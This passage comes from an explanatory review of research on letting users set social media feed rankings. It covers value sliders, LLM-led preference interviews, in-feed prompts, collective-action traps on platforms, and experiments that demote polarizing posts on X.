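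Their model has one user and two creators who compete for the top place. One creator's item is better, and the user benefits when it comes first. The best weights for the user turn out to follow a simple rule:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Variance measures noise. In an invented example, a "love" reaction has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, while a click has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 2 for the reaction and 4 for the click. Although the click is only a third as faithful, it should get twice the weight because the platform can predict it much more reliably.

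In this model, how easily creators can game a signal makes no difference to the user. Both creators put the same effort into gaming, so their efforts cancel out and the better item comes first as often as it would without gaming. That effort is still wasted, so the best weights for creators favour signals that are faithful and hard to game. Creators game least when there is so much noise that the ranking is almost random and effort hardly helps, or so little noise that a little effort can't change the result.

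The cancelling depends on the strong assumptions that gaming is equally hard for both creators and never makes an item better or worse for the user. In reality, some publishers are much better at clickbait than others, and misleading headlines waste readers' time. The result therefore doesn't show that platforms can ignore gaming's effect on users. The model also assumes that errors in predicting different behaviours are unrelated, so it leaves out the problem of counting the same thing twice.

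Milli and colleagues then tried the rule on web links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, using the six reactions Facebook offered. They needed a measure of value and chose the "love" reaction as an illustration, so another reaction counted as faithful if it tended to go with love. They worked out weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. They compared three sets of weights:

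| Weights | Where most of the weight goes |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness divided by variance | Love and "wow" |
| Faithfulness alone | Love and like |
| Facebook's own at the time | Equal for every reaction except like, which gets a fifth as much |

The weights that allowed for noise produced the most user value by this measure. They beat the weights based on faithfulness alone, which would have been the best if the predictions had no noise. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, though the researchers hadn't aimed at either.

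This is good evidence that noise matters, but weaker evidence that the chosen links were good for people, because the researchers used love both to set the weights and to define success. The independent measures of misinformation and source quality reduce that worry. The researchers also re-ranked old data, so publishers could not respond to the new weights.

The same reasoning should apply to value scores, which are noisy too. GPT-4o's scores for caring are especially inaccurate, so a platform might want to reduce the weight on caring and increase the weights on values it can measure better. But then a user who sets both caring and achievement to 1 doesn't get the equal weighting that the sliders show. The platform could hide this correction and let the slider represent only how important each value is to her, which would probably make her feed better but the display less transparent. The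 fairest solution might be to tell users, beside the slider, that the system is bad at recognising caring.

### A feed can only rank what it has

Weights can only affect the ranking of posts the system has already collected. Kolluri and colleagues' browser extension gathers about 70 posts from the user's "For You" feed on X before ranking them, and adds more as the user scrolls. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected between five and nine batches of about 30 posts each and showed participants the top 20. If no post in those batches mentions an achievement, the achievement slider has no effect.

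Suppose one post in a hundred is about protecting nature, and a user sets the weight for that value to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. An inventory of 200 posts contains about two such posts. They go to the top of a 20-post feed, and the other eighteen places go to posts that tie at 0, in X's original order. Nine-tenths of the feed is still X's usual selection, even though the user gave nature the highest weight the system allows.

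X has also filtered these posts for engagement before the sliders are applied. In the engagement feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected, values centred on the individual were on average more than twice as strong as values centred on other people, on a measure that counts posts near the top more heavily. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in these feeds, so a user who wants them has many posts to choose from, while a user who wants humility or tradition may have few. Giving two values equal weights can therefore produce very unequal amounts of each.

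A platform could do much better than a browser extension because it holds everything that people have posted. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect values to have a greater effect if the system applies them earlier, while it is still choosing candidate posts. For the user who likes nature, the platform could search millions of posts instead of 200, though it would still be limited to what people had written. It would have to label far more posts, but it could label each one once and use the scores for every reader, unless it adjusted them to individuals.

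### Keeping engagement in the sum

Neither system gives engagement a weight of its own. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that it could be one more term, but they found this unnecessary because X had already selected the posts for engagement. A platform that ranked its whole inventory by values alone would lose the information that predicted engagement provides about which subjects and people interest a user. If she turned up caring, the feed would rank the most caring posts on the network, about people and places she doesn't know, above a slightly less caring post from her sister.

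With engagement included, the formula becomes:

score = (w × predicted engagement) + the weighted sum of value scores

The new weight sets how much a value counts relative to engagement. Suppose the system puts predicted engagement on the same scale of 0 to 6, with a weight of 1, and the user sets the weight on caring to 0.5. Her sister's post has 5 for engagement and 4 for caring, so it scores 7. The stranger's post has 1 and 6, so it scores 4. A celebrity quarrel has 6 and 0, so it scores 6 and ranks between them. If she raises the weight on caring to 1, her sister's post scores 9, the stranger's scores 7, and the quarrel stays at 6 and drops to last.

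Whoever sets the engagement weight determines how much the sliders can change the feed. If the platform fixed it at 10, predicted engagement could contribute up to 60 points, while a single value at full strength could contribute no more than 6. Moving the sliders would still change the feed a little, but mostly by reordering posts with nearly equal predicted engagement. A user would have trouble telling this feed from one that gave her values substantial weight. She should therefore be able to see the engagement weight and preferably change it, even to a negative number if she wants fewer of the posts predicted to engage her.

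Keeping engagement in the sum also brings back the problem of overlapping terms. Engagement ranking already favours pleasure and novelty, so if a user raises the weights on those values, the sum may count them twice. If the user lowers those weights, the engagement term may partly offset the change.

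## Testing whether users can set the trade-offs themselves

Users who can see and change every weight still have to work out what they want, turn it into settings, and notice when the feed isn't what they meant. Researchers have tried to help them with questionnaires, sliders, descriptions in ordinary language, and prompts that appear while they scroll.

### Controls that do nothing

Adjustable feeds predate the language models that now score posts. In 2019 Rahul Bhargava and colleagues presented Gobo, which let people combine posts from several networks and control how rude or serious those posts were (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Feed Elicitation*). Gobo offered only a limited set of filters, according to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. Jaron Harambam and colleagues studied sliders that let news readers ask for more of one topic and less of another.

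Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues had already found in 2018 that people could be more satisfied with a feed that had controls, even when the controls didn't work. This placebo effect isn't very surprising, because a feed changes on every visit and users never see the one they would have had with different settings. If a user moves a slider marked "calm" and then sees two posts about gardening, they will probably credit the slider, though the posts might have appeared anyway.

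Asking users whether they feel in control doesn't show whether they are. A better test hides from them which feed their settings produced.

### Recognising a feed ranked by one value

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran such a test with 141 American X users in March 2025. Each participant answered a 57-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how much someone prioritizes each of Schwartz's 19 values. The researchers took the participant's four highest values, skipping any that no collected post expressed, and ranked posts from the participant's "For You" feed by one of these values at a time. The participant then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by the value, and judged which had more content reflecting that value.

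People picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of 564 trials, a share the researchers call recognisability. Guessing would produce 50%. As a rough model, suppose that in each trial people either saw the difference or guessed at random. They would then have seen the effect of ranking by a single value in only about 52% of trials, and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

The results varied a lot between values. These are nine of the 19:

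| Value | Trials | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% |
| Rule conformity | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82.4% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Hedonism | 39 | 69.2% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

The highest and lowest figures come from very few answers (4 correct out of 4 and 8 out of 17), so they are weak evidence. The gap between caring and self-directed actions is more informative. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that caring is easier to understand, and that X's engagement ranking already favours values such as novelty and independence, so ranking by those values changes the feed less.

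The labelling model's accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gap, since caring was among the values it labelled least accurately. Errors on single posts may matter less when people judge twenty posts together.

This experiment didn't involve any trade-offs, though. One value had a weight of 1 and the other eighteen had a weight of 0.

### Moving several sliders

In July 2025 Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all 19 sliders but could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them, depending on their group. They adjusted the sliders while watching their own feed change, then took four tests with new posts, each time choosing between X's order and the order their settings produced.

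People recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials when they had moved one slider and in 61.5% when they had moved more than one. Assuming they guessed whenever they couldn't tell the difference, and that half of those guesses were right, they could tell in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with more than one.

This makes sense if several values have to share twenty places in the feed. Someone who gives more weight to caring, achievement and tradition may see posts about a neighbour's casserole, a colleague's prize and a village wedding, which together look much like an ordinary feed.

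The statistical evidence for the drop is weaker than the percentages suggest. The main analysis tested for a steady decline as people moved more sliders, and the result wasn't significant (p = 0.14). The researchers then compared one slider with more than one and found a significant difference (p = 0.02), but they chose that comparison after seeing the results. An earlier pilot with 150 people had shown a similar drop after the first slider, followed by a plateau, which makes the finding more believable.

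People with more sliders didn't report significantly more effort. Some who could move only a few complained about having to choose, and some who could move all 19 said there were too many.

### A shuffled feed as a check

Participants who compared a value-ranked feed with X's knew what X usually showed them, so they could have picked the unfamiliar feed without noticing any values in it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 69 people, replacing X's order with a random shuffle of the same collection of posts. Recognisability was 71.1% for people who could move one slider and 69.4% for people who could move all 19. This is good evidence that people noticed the effects of their settings and were not just avoiding X's usual selection.

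People with all 19 sliders had recognized their own feed only 61.0% of the time when the alternative was X's ranking. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's ranking may already reflect users' values slightly, which would make it harder than a shuffled feed to tell apart from their own.

If that's right, it also casts doubt on the idea that moving several sliders confuses people, because the gap between one slider and 19 almost disappears when the comparison is with a shuffled feed. With only 32 people in one group and 37 in the other, the difference between the two experiments could easily be chance, but it is worth testing again before anyone designs an interface with a single slider.

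### Personal values and slider settings

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared slider settings with questionnaire answers for the 47 people in the main experiment who could move every slider. The correlation averaged 0.39 across participants and was positive for 44 of them. People who valued tradition more than achievement, for example, tended to set the tradition slider higher, but with many exceptions. Participants answered the questionnaire just before using the sliders, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

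A separate study, in which 13 people talked through their choices, helps explain the exceptions. One woman cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down because she expected people on Twitter to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Another participant turned up the achievement slider to get posts about AI, and was pleased when this also brought up a motivational speaker he liked. A third wanted to see the other political side without "it being presented to me in such a monstrous way".

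These are sensible reasons to want a feed that doesn't match one's values. They also show the risk of setting someone's weights from a questionnaire. A platform that did this for the first woman would show her more of the arguments she was trying to avoid.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that users tended to give similar weights to neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle and opposing weights to values on opposite sides. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.15. Its direction is also uncertain, because they define their distance measure so that neighbours score highest, and a negative correlation should then mean that neighbours got less similar weights. Either the definition or the sign is probably a mistake.

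### What a correlation of 0.06 means

The order of the same 47 people's value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this that today's ranking algorithms fail to reflect the values people would choose for their feeds.

The figure alone can't support that conclusion. Any ranking that ignores X's signals, even one that sorts posts by how often they contain the letter "e", would probably have a correlation near zero with X's order, whether or not it serves anyone. The correlation does show that the sliders changed the order thoroughly.

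The posts themselves are better evidence of what changed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues added up the value scores in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. On this measure, a value that went from absent to strongly present in all twenty posts would gain 42.4 points.

| Group of values | Average gain over X's feed |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence, such as caring | 4.47 |
| Openness to change, such as independent thinking | 3.83 |
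| Conservation, such as tradition | 1.31 |
| Self-enhancement, such as achievement | 1.27 |

The users got more posts about other people's welfare, though even the largest gain was only about a tenth of the maximum. Every group rose partly because posts that express no values tended to rank lower.

### Recognising a feed and wanting to read it

Recognisability is a reasonable first test of a control. If users can't tell whether a slider did anything, they can't correct it when it does the wrong thing, and any satisfaction they get from it may be a placebo effect. But a control could probably score close to 100% on this test by filling the feed with a single narrow topic, even if users would hate to read the result.

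Jahanbakhsh and colleagues didn't measure which of the two feeds people would rather use. They acknowledge that finding out would take a longer study, since each participant took part in a single session. Someone may happily read twenty posts about responsibility in a paid session and still go back to X's ranking within days. All the participants lived in the United States, so the results also don't show whether the sliders would make sense to people elsewhere.

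### What people ask for when they have 78 choices

Kolluri and colleagues studied how people use a longer list of values. They first interviewed 12 X users, who tried Alexandria with the values from one of its six source lists and then with the full library of 78. Ten preferred the full library. But everyone used it second, when they had more practice, and they may have preferred it just because it offered more values.

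The interviews are more useful for showing how people learn to use such a tool. One participant's first settings filled their feed with politics, so they went back to work out which values were responsible and which to lower. Another saw "obedient" in the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, and realised that she didn't want them. Many participants had no particular values in mind beforehand, so the list gave them something to react to as well as a way to record their preferences.

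Kolluri and colleagues then ran an experiment with 257 people. Of these, 44 had the full library, and the rest had one source list each. After the first re-ranking, participants had ten minutes to browse their feed and change the settings. People with the full library set about 38 of the 78 values on average, so they can't have weighed each one very carefully against the others.

People with the full library most often raised knowledge (72.3% of people), usefulness (56.8%) and wisdom (54.5%). They most often lowered spam (43.2%), collectivism (43.2%) and adherence to norms (40.9%). Knowledge and collectivism were among the five values that everyone in this group saw first, which probably made people more likely to set them.

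Having more choices also changed the weights people gave to particular values. The table shows average weights, from −1 to 1.

| Value | With one source list | With the full library |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of content | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Wisdom | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Cheerful | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Adherence to norms | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| Restraint | −0.45 | −0.25 |
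| Spam, reposts, bots | −0.70 | −0.33 |

The two groups gave significantly different weights to 18 values, and the group with the full library gave 17 of them less weight. Kolluri and colleagues think people were being more precise. With the full library, someone could choose "broadminded", "tolerance" or "care, compassion, empathy" instead of using "equality" as the closest match.

Some of this may be because people leave more values at zero when they have 78 to look through, which pulls every average down. Since only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, the same proportional drop in every weight wouldn't change anyone's feed. The longer list could explain why wisdom and quality of content both lost about half their weight. It doesn't so easily explain why equality lost nearly all its weight, or why people ignored adherence to norms in the short list and lowered it in the long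 one.

The designer's choice of which values to list affects the trade-offs that users seem to be choosing freely. A platform that offered only "equality" could announce that its users care a lot about equality. When similar users were offered the full library of values, they gave equality almost no weight, though they may have been supporting much the same thing under other names.

The full library filled some gaps in the single-source lists. When people given a single-source list said which values were missing, two researchers agreed that the library contained a counterpart for 55 of the 84 answers, although their coding agreed only moderately overall. The library had nothing for some requests about identity, such as "queerness". The experiment also doesn't show whether people got better feeds, because it recorded their settings but not how much they liked the resulting posts.

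### The articulation gap

Sliders limit users to values someone else has listed and don't let them express conditional preferences, such as favoring caring posts only when the topic is politics. Users can now describe what they want in their own words, and a language model can apply that description directly to posts.

Popowski and colleagues argue that people struggle to write the description because they don't foresee the decisions a custom feed requires, even though they strongly want one. They call this the articulation gap. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have thought about how much sarcasm she can stand, and someone who asks for news may not have decided whether she also wants opinion. They find out when the wrong posts arrive, and by then they may have given up on the feed.

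The researchers connect this to two findings in psychology. People think they understand something until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan for the ideal case while overlooking what could go wrong. Librarians' traditional remedy is the reference interview, in which they treat a reader's first request as provisional and ask questions until both know what the reader wants.

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer of this kind with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. It works in three stages:

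1. Purpose: what the feed should do for the person, such as teach her something or help her relax.
2. Topics: which subjects belong in the feed, including borderline ones she may not have considered.
3. Qualities: the tone, framing and emotional effect she wants, and what would spoil a post for her.

The model interviews the person one question at a time and offers examples. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. When the model determines that it has enough information, it moves to the next stage. At the end it writes a detailed description of the feed, which the person can correct.

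Daniel, for example, might start by writing "fewer political videos". When asked about purpose, he might say that he wants to wind down before bed, and when asked about qualities, that he objects to shouting on any subject. A feed that follows his final description might then keep the election explainer and drop the video of the dog owners.

In its second use, the model turns the description into a feed by first discarding posts that are clearly irrelevant or unwanted, then rating the rest. The researchers separated these steps because, when they combined them, posts on forbidden subjects could get high ratings for their other qualities. The first step therefore acts as a filter rather than a negative weight, which those other qualities could outweigh.

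### Did the interview help?

Popowski and colleagues tested the interviewer with 400 Americans. Everyone first wrote a description with little guidance. Then about half had the interview, and the others wrote a second description after reading instructions that covered the same points, including purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. This comparison matters because people might do better on a second attempt just from having had more time to think.

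The system built two feeds for each participant from up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. Participants saw both feeds in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

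People in the interview group significantly preferred their second feed, while those in the written-instructions group showed no significant preference. The difference between the two groups was also significant, though Popowski and colleagues call it modest. The interview group liked 56% of the posts in their second feed, up from 50% in their first, and disliked 22%, down from 28%.

Some of the gains came from simple questions. One person had asked for game updates, scores and injury reports without naming a sport, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another had asked for news of "my community" without saying where that was. People apparently skim past a written instruction to "consider what topics you want" much more easily than a direct question such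 as "Which city?"

Interviewed participants also rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think the questions made them more critical. But participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked on it. A feed that suddenly covers northeast Ohio is easy to identify. The written instructions only partly control for this, because the interview took longer and, for some people, felt more personal.

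### Where the interview fell short

Nearly three people in ten preferred the feed they had described themselves. Some found the interview feed repetitive because it excluded all but a narrow kind of post. One person asked for *Star Wars* both times but got more of it from the first, simpler description. The interview had added so many other wishes that *Star Wars* counted for less.

The small collection of posts made this worse. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could help someone describe a post that nobody had written. A few people ended up with an empty feed.

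Popowski and colleagues describe the system's handling of priorities as a major weakness. People had complicated ideas about what mattered more and when, and three levels of importance couldn't represent them. The system also scored posts one at a time, so it couldn't meet requests for a balance between kinds of content. Ordinary language lets people state many more wishes than sliders do, but this system was weakest at trading one wish off against another, which sliders do precisely.

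The interviewer may also influence what users specify, since participants often repeated its suggestions and sometimes pasted them in. Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly form their preferences during the conversation and say that systems should present suggestions as provisional. That seems right, but an interviewer that always suggests "neutral, factual" first will probably lead many users to choose neutral, factual feeds. The five values on Alexandria's opening page have the same kind of influence.

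Participants didn't find the interview harder than writing, and they reported slightly less frustration and felt more successful. Their main complaint was that the model took a long time to reply.

The study compared the interview's result only with the person's own first description, so it shows that an interview improves on a few sentences typed into a box. It doesn't show that people would prefer the result to an engagement feed or a feed they had set with sliders, or that they would still like it a month later.

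### Correcting the feed while using it

Interviews and sliders both ask people to decide what they want before they start reading. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that this can't work for long, because people's wishes change, their clicks keep pulling the feed away from what they asked for, and few remember to go back to a settings page.

Their system, Compass, is a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user names something to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts", and Compass lists the kinds of video that fit. When a video comes up that may or may not fit, Compass asks her and revises the list based on her answer. If she watches several clips about video games and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding such clips. It also periodically summarises what she has been watching.

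Compass then acts on her preferences in three ways. It removes videos she wants to avoid before she sees them. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something she wants more of, it searches for matching videos in a background tab and watches and likes them on her behalf, so that YouTube's recommender will offer more. This is a strange solution, since it fakes revealed preferences to serve her stated ones. If the recommendations don't change fast enough, Compass inserts matching videos directly.

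Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people over ten days, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version without prompts and had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed.

| Measure | Full Compass | Without ongoing support |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching what people wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
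| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

In the first row, seven people with access to a settings page made one preference refinement in total, while people with the full version made 92, 73 of them directly in the feed. One person with the settings page forgot that the system existed, and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". The two groups found their versions equally easy to use.

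The improvement in the feed is harder to interpret because the full version both prompted people and kept realigning the feed automatically. It ran the background searches about 21 times per person, compared with about 6 in the other group. Barua and colleagues attribute much of the better match to this automatic realignment. A version that realigned the feed without asking questions might have done nearly as well, at least for people whose wishes stayed the same.

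Compass did not significantly change how well the feed avoided unwanted videos or whether people felt their time was well spent. The researchers reasonably treat all their results as suggestive, since they recruited 15 people through personal connections and word of mouth and paid them $80 each. Participants knew the prompts were there, so their greater feeling of control could be partly a placebo effect. A placebo effect is less likely to explain the counts of matching videos.

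Compass also provides little evidence about trade-offs between values. The preferences people created were mostly about topics, such as "Beatles History" and "Champions League", although some people wanted to avoid violent or low-quality videos. Participants couldn't set how much each preference counted relative to the others. One participant expected to see all their interests about equally and was disappointed.

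### Comparing the methods

The main results of these studies can't be compared directly, because one measures how often participants recognised a feed (76.1% of trials), another how often they preferred it (48% of cases) and another what share of its videos they found relevant (49.3%). None of the experiments directly compared sliders, interviews and prompts.

The methods seem to fail in different places, which suggests combining them. An interview could help a user discover what she wants and choose a few sliders for her to start with. The sliders would let her set how much each wish counts, which interviews handle badly. Occasional prompts would catch settings that turned out wrong, since she is unlikely to look for them herself. To test this, researchers would need to offer people the combined system and an engagement feed for several months, include a group whose sliders do nothing, and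 see which feeds people keep using.

| Method | Effort for the user | What she can express | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values questionnaire | 57 questions, once | Her general values, which may differ from what she wants to read | 141 people recognised single-value feeds in 76.1% of trials |
| Sliders for 19 values | A few minutes, though some people find 19 too many | How much each value counts, without conditions | 250 people; 72.6% recognisability with one slider moved and 61.5% with more |
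| Library of 78 values | Browsing or searching a long list | More specific values, including humour and quality | 10 of 12 people preferred it to a shorter list; 257 people's settings |
| Short written description | A few sentences | Anything she thinks to mention | Used as the baseline for the interview; extra instructions brought no significant gain |
| Interview with a language model | A series of questions, with slow replies | Purpose, topics, tone and exclusions, but only rough priorities | About 200 people; 48% preferred the result to their own description and 29% the reverse |
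| Prompts during use | Brief answers while scrolling | Mostly topics, with no weights between them | 15 people over ten days; 49.3% of videos matched their wishes, against 20.3% without ongoing support |

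## Effects of a feed on people other than its user

Even if interviews, sliders and prompts together made every feed match its user's wishes exactly, all users could still end up worse off than if none of them had changed a setting. What a user reads affects what they pass on to friends, how they treat their neighbours, and which posts are worth writing for an audience like them. A user's settings reflect these effects on others only if the user chooses to consider them.

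### A hundred people and one slider

Imagine a network with 100 users and a slider for divisive posts, the kind that stir up contempt for the other political side. A user who raises it gains 2, because her feed becomes more gripping. But she also shares more of these posts and gets a bit ruder to people who disagree with her, which costs every user 0.05, herself included. (The numbers are invented.)

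| Users who raise the slider | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.95 | −0.05 | −3 |
| 40 | 0 | −2 | −120 |
| 99 | −2.95 | −4.95 | −297 |
| 100 | −3 | – | −300 |

When a user raises the slider, she gains 2 and each of the 100 people in the group, including her, loses 0.05, for a total loss of 5. Raising it therefore leaves her 1.95 better off, whatever the others do. So everybody raises it, and each ends up with 2 − (100 × 0.05) = −3. If nobody had raised it, each would have had 0.

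Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody in the example is confused or acting on impulse, so a better interview or a clearer slider wouldn't help. Setting a good example wouldn't help much either, because a user who lowers her slider while the other 99 keep theirs up sees her payoff fall from −3 to −4.95.

The conclusion depends on how much harm each decision does. If each decision instead lowered every user's total by 0.01, they would each end up with 1 after everyone raised the slider, and personal control would have benefited them. The break-even harm is 0.02, the gain divided by the number of people who share the harm. In a network of a million people who all affect each other equally, it would be 0.000002, far too little for anyone to notice.

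The example also assumes that people want divisive posts, and the evidence for this is mixed. The people who tried Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders mostly got more posts about other people's welfare, but none of the 19 sliders was for political contempt. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences still had about as much hostility towards the other side as Twitter's own ranking. This roughly fits the example, because a post that insults Republicans mostly hurts people other than the Democrats who enjoy it.

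### Students who would pay to switch everyone off

The best evidence that individual choices on social media can add up to something people don't want concerns whole platforms. Economists usually measure an app's value to someone by asking how much she would need to be paid to give it up. This assumes that she would be as well off after giving it up as she would be if the app didn't exist, but a student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may miss the invitations they now send there.

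Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, therefore separate two quantities:

value of using the app = well-being as a user − well-being as a non-user while others use it

value of the app's existence = well-being as a user − well-being if nobody uses it

Suppose a student's well-being is 0 if nobody has Instagram, −2 if everyone has it, and −5 if everyone except her has it. When everyone else has it, she gains 3 by using it, so she does, but she would be better off by 2 if nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

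In 2023, researchers looked for such traps among American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping her account and being paid to deactivate it for four weeks, until the researchers had narrowed down the lowest sum she would accept. A computer would then generate an offer, which she could receive only if it was higher than that sum, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

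The students answered for three situations. In the first, nobody else at their university deactivated. In the second, the researchers had asked all the other participating students to deactivate in exchange for money. In the third, a single decision would deactivate everyone's account, including the student's own, and students could give up money to make that happen.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
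|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit when others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment needed for everyone to quit | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

The negative figures mean the average user would have paid for everyone to quit. Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid for the others to stop. The same questions about map apps, which have little social side, gave a large positive value for the apps' existence, so the students weren't just expressing a dislike of phones. A later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the most common reason people stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out, which 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave as their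 main motive.

The middle row of payments matters for the slider example because about 70% of users wanted to be paid to leave even when others had been asked to leave too. Many students would apparently like to be among the few who stay. If so, everyone would have a reason to break a pact to quit, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and getting people to agree wouldn't be enough.

The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to give their account names and take part, and the Instagram users who refused were less likely to want a world without Instagram (39%, against 57% of those who agreed). The median Instagram user put a small positive value on the platform's existence. The two ways of asking also give different answers about which platform is worse, since only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer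 a world without TikTok, although 60% put a negative value on it when money was involved.

The mass deactivation never took place. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and the researchers recruited far fewer. They admit that their instructions, which made the deactivation sound likely, come close to deception. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of it happening at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

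The experiment didn't involve feed settings, and fear of missing out is a different kind of harm from political contempt. But the experiment undermines the argument that people must benefit from whatever they choose, and the case for letting users set every weight themselves relies on that argument.

### Scoring posts for harm to democracy

A rule that applied to everyone would solve the 100 users' problem. For example, the platform could give divisive posts a negative weight that no user can remove. Who should choose that weight is a separate question. The system would first need a way to score how divisive each post is.

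Bernstein and colleagues propose scoring a feed's effects on people other than its user in much the same way as other values, but with definitions taken from survey questions and coding manuals that social scientists have already tested.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, tried this first with a measure of anti-democratic attitudes from political science. It has eight parts:

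- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep one's distance from the other side
- judging disputed facts by party loyalty

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rated each political post on all eight. The researchers then added up the ratings and moved posts with high totals lower in the feed.

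The instructions for one part, which Bernstein and colleagues reprint, show how much a rating depends on the details. A post gets 1 out of 3 for supporting political violence if it contains no such support, no partisan name-calling, and no emotion or exaggeration. It gets 2 if it has name-calling or emotion but doesn't support violence, and 3 if it has all of these. A furious post that doesn't mention violence therefore scores 2. The instructions don't cover a post that calmly recommends violence, so the model has to rate such a post without guidance.

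Jia and colleagues had people score a prepared set of posts for anti-democratic attitudes, then showed the posts in different feeds to 1,380 Democrats and Republicans. Moving the anti-democratic posts down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. GPT-4's scores agreed well with the human ones (a correlation of 0.75), and a feed that used them had the same effect on another 558 people. Participants didn't enjoy these feeds less or see them as a threat to free speech. But the researchers had chosen the posts, so the study didn't test what would happen in people's own feeds.

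### Reordering people's own feeds on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the same eight-part measure to X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a later version in 2025. In the summer of 2024, during the American election campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feed as it loaded. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven.

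A language model identified the political posts and counted how many of the eight attitudes each expressed. Posts with at least four counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. In one experiment, the extension moved all such posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra ones that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

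Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth, asked while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects run in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their feed, so few could have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in emotion had faded by the final survey.

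The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, inserting about 11 posts a day had as large an effect as demoting about 85. Perhaps the first few hostile posts cause most of the effect, or the inserted posts were worse than the ones people usually see. Nobody knows whether a week's effect grows or disappears over several months.

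### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much longer experiment. Researchers around the world submitted designs for better rankings, a panel of judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. The experiment randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these five rankings or to the platforms' usual order. A browser extension applied the new rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025.

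The five rankers worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if they scored well for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities.
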